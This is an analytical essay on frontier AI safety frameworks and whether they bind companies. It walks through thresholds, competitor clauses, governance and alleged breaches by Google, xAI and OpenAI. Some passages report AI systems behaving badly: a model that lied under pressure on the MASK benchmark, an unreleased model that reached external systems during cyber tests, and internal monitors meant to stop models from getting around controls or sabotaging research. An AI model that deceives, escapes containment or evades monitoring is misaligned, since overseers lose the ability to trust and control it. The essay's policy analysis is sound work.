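# Frontier AI safety frameworks as constraints on companies and as protection from liability

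## What frontier safety frameworks are and what it would mean for one to bind

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable AI models for severe risks and respond to the results. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the risks that frameworks usually cover as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority of companies add others, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination.

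The first frameworks were voluntary, and much of what companies write in them still is. The company that writes a framework also runs most of the tests, interprets the results, decides what to release and can rewrite the document afterwards, so it is unclear whether frameworks change what companies do or mainly help them defend what they would have done anyway. This uncertainty matters more now than in 2023 because legislators have started to base laws on these documents. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains.

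### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow the same sequence, though they differ in detail. For example, suppose a company has finished training a language model called Heron and wants to sell access to it.

The company's framework begins with a list of risk categories, the kinds of severe harm the company watches for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. The most common categories in them are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For biological weapons, the company works out a threat model, meaning a plausible path from the AI model to the harm. In this threat model, someone with a science degree but no experience with pathogens asks Heron for laboratory guidance and gets far enough to make one.

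The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Heron's framework sets the threshold at "substantial help" to a novice of this sort. Real thresholds use similar wording. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR reproduces, is "meaningful" assistance to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. A model meets Anthropic's 2025 threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons. Nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds, but few of them contain numbers. METR singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks.

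The company then runs evaluations to test whether Heron has reached the threshold. It asks the model questions written by experts. It also runs an uplift trial, in which one group of novices plans a laboratory task with Heron's help, another group has only the internet, and biologists compare the results. The testers try to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that refuses to answer during a test may still have the ability. Seven of the twelve companies commit to this kind of full elicitation. Some also leave a buffer, so that a result slightly below the threshold counts as a warning. If the group with Heron gets twice as many steps right as the other group, someone at the company has to decide whether that difference is "substantial".

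If the answer is yes, the framework lists the safeguards that Heron needs. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run Heron without any restrictions. Others apply to the product, such as filters that block questions about pathogens or monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. A finding like this one, which commits the company in advance to a stated action, is called a trigger. The framework also sets when safeguards must be in place. OpenAI requires safeguards against "High" capabilities before it releases a model, but against "Critical" capabilities while the model is still in development, whether or not it plans a release. METR counts nine companies that state conditions for holding back a release and eight that state conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some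 companies provide for deleting a model's weights and others only for a pause.

Heron's filters will take two months to build and the launch is in three weeks, so somebody has to decide whether the launch can go ahead. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how that company makes such decisions. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends to the company's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observed in *International AI Safety Report* that several leading developers also refer to safety cases in their frameworks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them.

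When Heron goes on sale, the company publishes a system card (some companies call it a "model card"), a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders learn about the earlier steps mainly from this document, and the company chooses what goes into it.

### Where frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 and worked with Anthropic on the first example, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published on 19 September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause training, delay release or do both whenever the company's ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

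A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general design. It says a good policy has five parts: limits (which observations would show that it is unsafe to go on), protections, evaluations, a response that includes readiness to pause, and accountability. METR also foresaw the objection that cautious companies would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead, and it proposed an exception in response. A company that had exhausted other means of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, might in some scenarios carry on. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Competitor clauses, which let a company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, are similar exceptions, though they need not impose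 such demanding conditions.

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it called "a living document". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came next, and in August 2024 METR compared the three.

By then governments had taken up the idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to set out what the company would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", the signatories would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep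 the risk below the threshold. But the companies themselves assess whether the remaining risk is low enough, their approaches "may evolve" provided they explain the change in public, and the document contains no penalty for a company that does nothing.

The deadline spurred companies to publish. Bengio and colleagues counted at least twelve companies with frameworks in November 2025 and dated more than half of the announcements to that year. METR had already listed the same twelve in March 2025, so the rush must have come in the first three months, around the French summit. METR's December 2025 edition, which was still posted in November 2026, still lists twelve. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six as having published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. It treats the other two as partial cases, because IBM only summarised its existing practices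 and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count all eight as having broken their promise.

New laws have since led to a second kind of document, the compliance framework, which explains how a company's practices meet legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published one in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers requirements in California and the European Union. It kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A company with both kinds of document can owe legal duties under its compliance framework and make its more ambitious promises in the other.

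### Two accounts of what a framework does

On one account, a framework binds a company by setting rules before commercial pressure builds. Before Heron exists, no launch date or sales forecast depends on it, and managers can agree fairly calmly that a model with a certain ability needs certain safeguards. Once Heron exists, customers, investors and rivals all push for release. A public rule made earlier makes it harder to give way, because employees can point to it and journalists can quote it. Holden Karnofsky, whose work Zhang and colleagues summarise, called such rules "if-then commitments" and argued that they also let people who disagree about whether catastrophe is near agree on what to do if a test comes out badly. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early defence of the idea, argued that such rules serve those who want limits on AI development, because companies can keep scaling only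 if evaluations allow it. METR argued that a company that wants to keep building stronger models must first succeed at the protective measures, so the rule directs money and staff towards safety work well before anyone has to consider a pause.

The rival account holds that a framework mainly supplies evidence of care, which protects the company in court, before legislators and in public. The central idea in court is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care for which an injured person can sue. If somebody used Heron to hurt people, the victims' lawyers would have to show, among other things, that the company had been careless. A published procedure and test records help the company argue that it had taken reasonable care. A legislature can go further and enact a safe harbor, a legal rule that protects a party from liability if it meets listed conditions, as the Illinois bill SB 3444 proposed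 for frontier developers. If publishing a framework is one of the conditions, the company must publish one to qualify for the protection.

A company can use its framework to argue to legislators that the industry already has sensible rules and that a law should copy them. The results in US states are consistent with this argument having some influence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which analyzed state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding proposals won little support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That pattern could have other causes, such as lobbying unrelated to frameworks or legislators' caution about a technology they found hard to judge.

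The protective account doesn't require bad faith. Safety staff may write a framework in earnest, and the company's lawyers may still find it useful. But Jonas Schuett, another scholar whom Zhang and colleagues discuss, argued that the expense of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only on the surface. METR said in its 2023 proposal that it did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, and it asked for regulation as well.

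Reviews of the documents give the sceptics some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices already in use among its peers would have scored 54%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. Both reviews describe how much freedom companies have kept for themselves, but finding out how a company used that freedom requires looking at its decisions.

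The two accounts can also be true of the same document. A company that holds back dangerous models will have better evidence of care than one that does not. But a framework written for protection can also create legal risk, because misleading statements may now bring civil liability under SB 53, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A company that cared only about protection would therefore have reason to promise little and to word its promises loosely.

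### Five questions to ask of a commitment

A commitment is binding, as the word is used here, if it makes a company act differently than it otherwise would. Lawyers use the word for a duty that a court or regulator can enforce. A commitment can meet one definition without meeting the other. A statute that requires only what a company already does has no effect on its behavior, while a company may keep a voluntary promise it would otherwise break because breaking it would drive away staff. Five questions help to tell whether a commitment binds.

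One test of whether a framework binds is whether its rules name a definite action. Meta's framework, in METR's excerpts, says that if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development", so an outsider could tell if Meta broke the rule. xAI's framework sets out procedures that the company "may utilize", and it is hard to see what would count as breaking that.

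Whether a framework binds depends partly on who judges whether its rules apply. With Heron, the decision depended on whether twice as many correct steps counted as "substantial" help, and the people who decided wanted to sell the model. An internal review group may help if it has independent authority, but OpenAI's group has the role of making recommendations. The alternative is external verification, in which someone outside the company checks whether it followed its framework or whether its claims about risk are sound.

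How far a framework binds a company also depends on who can change it and when. All twelve companies in METR's survey provide for updating their frameworks, but only eight state conditions for halting development. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026, including the February version that dropped the pause commitment. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Revision can be reasonable, since the science of testing is young and an old rule may turn out to measure the wrong thing. It is suspicious when a company loosens a threshold that it already knows, or can guess, its next model will cross.

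Whether the decision differed from what the company would otherwise have done is the hardest of the five questions to answer, because nobody can observe the company without its framework. If the company does hold Heron back for two months to build the filters, the rule may be the reason, or the company may have waited anyway because business customers would have refused to buy a model without filters. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 when their tests could not rule out that new models might help people to make biological weapons. Their frameworks called for caution at that point, but the companies also had reason to act out of ordinary prudence and fear of scandal. Stronger evidence would be a visible loss that the company was trying to avoid, such as a lost contract, or a record of managers who wanted to release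 a model and found that they could not.

A company that breaches a purely voluntary framework may face only bad publicity. A statute can add a civil penalty, which is money that a public authority seeks from the offender without a criminal charge. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million under SB 53, and Zhang and colleagues put the maximum for repeat violations under New York's similar RAISE Act at $3 million. A statute may also give private parties the right to sue, so that enforcement does not depend on a public official's priorities or budget. Without that right, an injured person must rely on general law, mainly negligence, where a broken commitment in a framework is one piece of evidence among others.

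## How the wording of a framework leaves decisions to the company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says of dangerous models, "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards meet that standard. A firmly worded promise can therefore rule out very little when its standard is this loose.

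OpenAI still uses this text, which dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in September it applied the framework's thresholds to GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

### Verbs and standards

In a framework, "will" usually creates a duty, while "may" leaves the company a choice. OpenAI "will release information" about its test results for major deployments, and a reader can check whether it has. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, under xAI's August 2025 text the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

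A company that says it "expects to" do something is only making a forecast. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company announced its August 2026 rewrite only after determining that its Astra model might have reached that level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not done what it expected to do, but it had broken no promise. Even "will" can give company officials a power instead of a duty. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "will make the ultimate determination".

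A framework's standards leave more decisions to the company than its verbs do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The framework requires a report on the safeguards, with evidence of how well they work and an assessment of the remaining risk, but it sets no limit on how large that risk may be. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new text's clearer structure but objected that its safeguards sections lack any "level of assurance", so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

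OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm is acceptable. A company could call either a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster "sufficiently minimized" without contradicting the text. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no company that states its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes the absence of quantitative risk thresholds.

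A framework's layout can make its requirements ambiguous. OpenAI's table of thresholds requires safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues harmful ends of its own, before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. In the next column, OpenAI describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The requirement could therefore cover every High cyber model or only those that can also act alone for long periods, and a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex depended on which reading was correct.

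The firmest wording in the table is "halt further development", which applies at the Critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said this wording had committed OpenAI to a pause. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's competitor clause applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust" its own requirements. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can check the public acknowledgment, but OpenAI itself decides whether the other conditions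 are met. It promises to share information to support the comparison with the rival.

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival launches a comparable model whose filters stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stop only 21% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent such a large reduction, but that depends on how much harm OpenAI thinks the rival's model has already made possible.

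The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little once the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But each model released with weaker safeguards becomes part of the market against which the next company measures its own risk, so small relaxations can add up to a large one across the industry.

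Other companies' thresholds, safeguards or deployment decisions can depend on what rivals do. Meta's critical threshold covers only a model that "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model that merely matches a dangerous competitor may never cross it. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones, and version 3.0 of its framework lets the company justify deployment by showing that a model adds only a small amount of risk over competitors' models. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival lacked equivalent ones. By contrast, rivals' new releases cannot change the baseline for OpenAI's biology threshold, which is fixed at 2021.

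### A "High" model taken through OpenAI's text

Suppose the company that built Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier example, has adopted OpenAI's text word for word. Heron gives novices a lot of help with biological weapons, its best filters will take two months to build, and the launch is in three weeks. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, so the company cannot exclude Heron at the outset.

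Heron first goes through automated tests and scores above the "indicative thresholds" that the company set in advance. But the finding that a model is High also "reflects holistic judgment", and the Safety Advisory Group can ask experts for a deeper study. If the group then decides that Heron's help is not "meaningful", the company can sell Heron without any of the High safeguards.

Suppose the group does rate Heron High. The table then calls for misuse safeguards "meeting High standard" and refers to an appendix. The appendix lists examples that the company "could consider", and the list is explicitly not definitive. The company chooses the safeguards, how to test them and what score counts as a pass. It could drop the two-month filters, rely on refusal training and account monitoring, and set a pass mark that these already meet. The security appendix is stricter because it introduces its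 list of practices with "We will require".

The advisory group then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or suggest narrower terms, such as access for vetted customers only. It must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning comparable models from other companies. A competitor's reckless release can therefore strengthen Heron's case for releasing its own model, even if Heron never invokes the competitor clause or gives the public notice that the clause requires. Outside experts may not be involved at all, because the company brings in independent testers only if it thinks a release warrants them and "when available and feasible".

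If the group still objects, the chief executive or a designee can reject its advice. That person makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and appoints the group's members and its chair. The decision can also be made without consulting the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The framework does forbid the release of a High model whose risks the company has not sufficiently minimized, but a chief executive who disagrees with the group and considers the safeguards good enough has complied with that rule. Even one who admitted that the safeguards were inadequate, and so would appear to break the rule, could point to the power to accept residual risk. The board can reverse a decision to release Heron "where necessary", but if it does nothing, the model goes on sale.

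The company would clearly violate the framework if it skipped the automated tests, prepared no report on the safeguards, or published nothing about a major release. It would also violate it by lowering its safeguards to match a rival's without telling the public. These duties have some value. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations, which the company must investigate. But the duties mostly govern how the company reaches a decision, so it could perform all of them and still launch Heron on the planned day.

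### What an affordance analysis adds

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of the same text. It uses a method from affordance theory, which began in psychology as an account of what objects make possible for the people who use them. For example, a football makes a game possible, but only for someone who can play and has others to play with.

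The method sorts the effects of an object, here a policy document, by strength. The strongest effects are demanding an action and refusing to permit it, and nobody can work around either. Weaker effects are requesting, encouraging or discouraging an action, and the neutral effect is allowing it. The analyst also asks whom each effect applies to, which depends on whether people know about the option, have the skill to use it and have the standing to do so.

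The researchers applied these labels to OpenAI's provisions for the chief executive, the advisory group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from the research literature into 24 categories. On their reading, the framework requests some evaluation in three of these categories but does not demand any. They also read it as encouraging the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allowing the chief executive to release more dangerous ones, especially if other developers have done so.

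As evidence about the chief executive, they cite the powers that would let Heron's company overrule its advisers, and control over the money and staff for carrying out the framework. They classed the board's oversight as only a request and doubted its independence, partly because Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-led the committee. They relied on a May 2024 announcement for Altman's role, but OpenAI had reorganised the committee without him in September 2024, a year before they wrote.

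The finding about the chief executive's power is sound, because the framework explicitly grants it. The framework also explicitly lets the board overturn a decision, so "requests" seems too weak a label for the board's power. The claim that the framework encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities is more doubtful. It rests on OpenAI's removal of the "low" and "medium" labels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its safety work, and leaving out a category permits release but hardly encourages it.

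Coggins and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's framework demands nothing depends heavily on their remark that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning no policy could demand anything, and the method could not distinguish Meta's promise to stop development from xAI's "may". Whether a company can work around a rule depends largely on who enforces it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation, and California's law requiring companies to follow their frameworks took effect only in January 2026. Their conclusion holds in a narrow sense, since nobody can deduce from the text alone that OpenAI will put a particular safeguard in place. But it doesn't show what OpenAI does in practice, and they note that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for problems such as deception and bias, which fall outside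 the framework's main categories.

### How twelve frameworks compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which allows a comparison between companies. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for decisions. Each framework received between 0% (no mention) and 100% (exemplary) on every criterion, and a passage with "we may consider" scored lower than one with "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

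| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysis and limits | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
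| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

Some of the lowest scores are on points a company could settle in one sentence. No company promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. At least half of the twelve companies scored zero for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Nine scored zero for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. The median score for measures against loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight, was 6%, mostly because companies described research plans instead of safeguards.

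The scores measure what companies have written down. A company earns credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and a company with careful practices but a brief document scores badly. Meta finished a point above Google DeepMind, partly because Google DeepMind's wording leaves more to the company's discretion. But AI Lab Watch, a rating that also covers other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Gaps of a point or two in the table mean little, since reasonable graders could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

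### Does immature science justify flexible wording?

Companies can reasonably avoid exact numbers because nobody can yet measure these risks well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It explained that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

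Flexible wording can also favour caution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it settled on that rating. A company bound only by a fixed test score might have waited for that score before acting.

A probability limit written into an AI safety framework today would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. American and European guidance for large aircraft does set such a limit, of about one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure. Engineers can work with that figure because they have long records of how parts fail, but no such record exists for novices who try to build a weapon with a chatbot's help.

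The history of nuclear power weakens the companies' argument, however. The United States licensed commercial reactors for decades before its regulator adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. During that time, plants had to withstand a set list of accidents and have several barriers against a release of radiation, and a government body, rather than the operators, decided whether they could run. Uncertainty about the odds of an accident was a reason for wide safety margins and for a decision-maker outside the company. AI developers may have even more reason for wide margins because, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out, older industries learned from their accidents, and some AI harms could be irreversible.

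The same study's scores help to distinguish weaknesses caused by immature science from those that companies have chosen. A framework that combined the best existing passages on risk analysis would score only 39% in that category, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. In governance, such a framework would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Immature science can explain why OpenAI writes "meaningful" where an engineer would want a number, but not why the chief executive appoints the advisers or why outside testing is optional. Without any advance in measurement, a company could promise to treat a threshold as crossed until its tests rule that out, or to release a High model only with its advisory group's consent.

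## Evaluations and reports that were promised and missed

The duties a company can most clearly break are procedural, such as running a test or publishing a report by a certain date. In 2025 and 2026, critics accused Google, xAI and OpenAI of breaking such duties. The cases differ a good deal in seriousness, since a report that arrives three weeks late is a smaller failure than a test that nobody ran. In the best-known case, OpenAI and its critics disagree about what the rule required.

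Several of the charges come from the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies on a website called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case. A campaign group has reason to read every rule strictly, so its charges need checking against what the companies wrote.

### Documents that came late

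Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In July 2023, Google and six other companies had promised the White House that they would publish a report on each significant new model they released, including safety test results. Google said that this release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

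The charge that Google published the model card late is strong, because the White House promise covered public releases, with no exception for experimental ones, and the public could use the model from the first day. For three weeks nobody outside the company could check Google's tests, but the delay does not show that Google skipped them.

xAI missed a deadline by longer. Under the Seoul commitments it was to publish a framework before the French summit of February 2025. It did publish a draft that month, but Gallagher describes the document as mostly placeholders, and the fuller version came out in August, six months late. In July, between the two, xAI launched Grok 4, its most capable model at the time. Gallagher reports no explanation from the company. Anyone can verify this breach from the dates, although xAI still did more than the six signatories that have published nothing.

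### Google's unpublished tests of Deep Think

Critics asked whether Google had run the required tests at all for its update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends more computing time on each problem. The update, released on 12 February 2026, scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model that Google had evaluated for safety.

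Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any for its Deep Think update. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

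The gap between the two scores probably overstates how much the underlying model had changed, because part of the gap comes from the extra computing time. The puzzles also do not measure skill with pathogens or cyberattacks. But the clause depends on performance, whatever its cause, and a score that more than doubled would be hard to call immaterial.

Google's answers are somewhat hard to reconcile, since a company that thought the old evaluations sufficient would have had little need for new ones. They do answer the charge that it tested nothing, though only on Google's word. Outsiders can confirm only the failure to disclose. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews major AI releases, also complained about this in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, calling it "rather unacceptable" that Google had released the update without any discussion of safety. The claim about an unannounced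 model is weaker, because Gallagher bases it on the timing of the two releases.

### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI ran a test, published the result and released the model anyway. Its August 2025 framework contained a rare thing, a numerical limit on release, which used a benchmark called MASK. Testers record a model's answer to a neutral question and then ask again in a setting that rewards a false answer. The score is the share of cases in which the model contradicts its own earlier answer. According to Gallagher, xAI's rule barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%.

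xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. There is something to this, since a coding tool spends less of its time answering questions of the kind that MASK asks. But Gallagher mentions no exception for coding models in the framework, and argues that the danger of losing control of a model is greater when it acts on a computer than when it only talks. A coding agent also reports on its own work, and a programmer who reads that the tests have passed may not check.

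This is the strongest charge against any of the three companies, because the rule set a numerical limit and the model was well over it. The charge also has support from outside the Midas Project. *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, a news report by Drew from the week California's governor signed SB 53, made the same accusation in its headline.

xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%. Gallagher calls this figure an "honesty rate", which must be a slip, because a model that was honest only 49% of the time would have failed. The result complied with the rule by a single point. xAI may have trained the model until it passed, and a limit ought to make a company do that, although a model can improve on one benchmark without becoming more honest elsewhere. The limit was also lax to begin with, since it tolerated false answers in almost half of the cases.

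### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code over long tasks. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate at scale. OpenAI set a benchmark threshold for each skill. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It also succeeded in 80% of scenarios that involved attacking simulated networks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

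These results did not prove that the model had reached the High threshold, since the simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones. OpenAI still rated the model High because it could not rule this out.

The rating brought several requirements. To limit misuse by outsiders, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added monitors that block dangerous exchanges, and required identity checks from people who often use the riskier functions. The dispute concerns another requirement, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to stop a model with strong hacking skills, at work inside OpenAI, from getting around the company's controls or sabotaging its research.

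An appendix to the framework lists five claims that OpenAI could use, alone or together, to show that such safeguards are good enough. For instance, OpenAI could show that the model cannot act autonomously, that monitors detect and stop harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access it needs to do damage. The evidence is supposed to go into a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group.

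About five months before the release, OpenAI had started monitoring the models its staff used, and it had since extended this to all internal use of Codex through standard tools. But the monitors reviewed the model's actions only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded in the system card that they did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report". Gallagher puts it more mildly than OpenAI did, saying the measures "may not appear to meet" the standard.

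The two sides largely agree about what OpenAI had in place but disagree about whether the framework required more. In a note in the same card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High cyber model needed these safeguards, when it had meant them only for models that also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and it promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

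Five days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project objected that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the launch.

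Other critics rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz reports that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, investigated separately and found the company's explanations unconvincing. Mowshowitz agreed, finding the passage unambiguous. He believed that OpenAI had violated its framework and thought the stricter rule was the right one anyway.

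One reader found the wording ambiguous long before anyone had a stake in how it was read. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, stated that High cyber capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, and noted that long-range autonomy might be the crucial trigger. The post weakens the critics' claim that only one reading was possible. It is also awkward for OpenAI, which had ten months to settle a question that an outsider had raised in public within weeks of the framework's publication.

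The rest of the framework supports the critics' reading. In a separate table of capabilities it is still researching, OpenAI lists, as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat this entry. OpenAI could answer that the entry is tentative and that the cybersecurity rule makes the report a firm requirement for one category.

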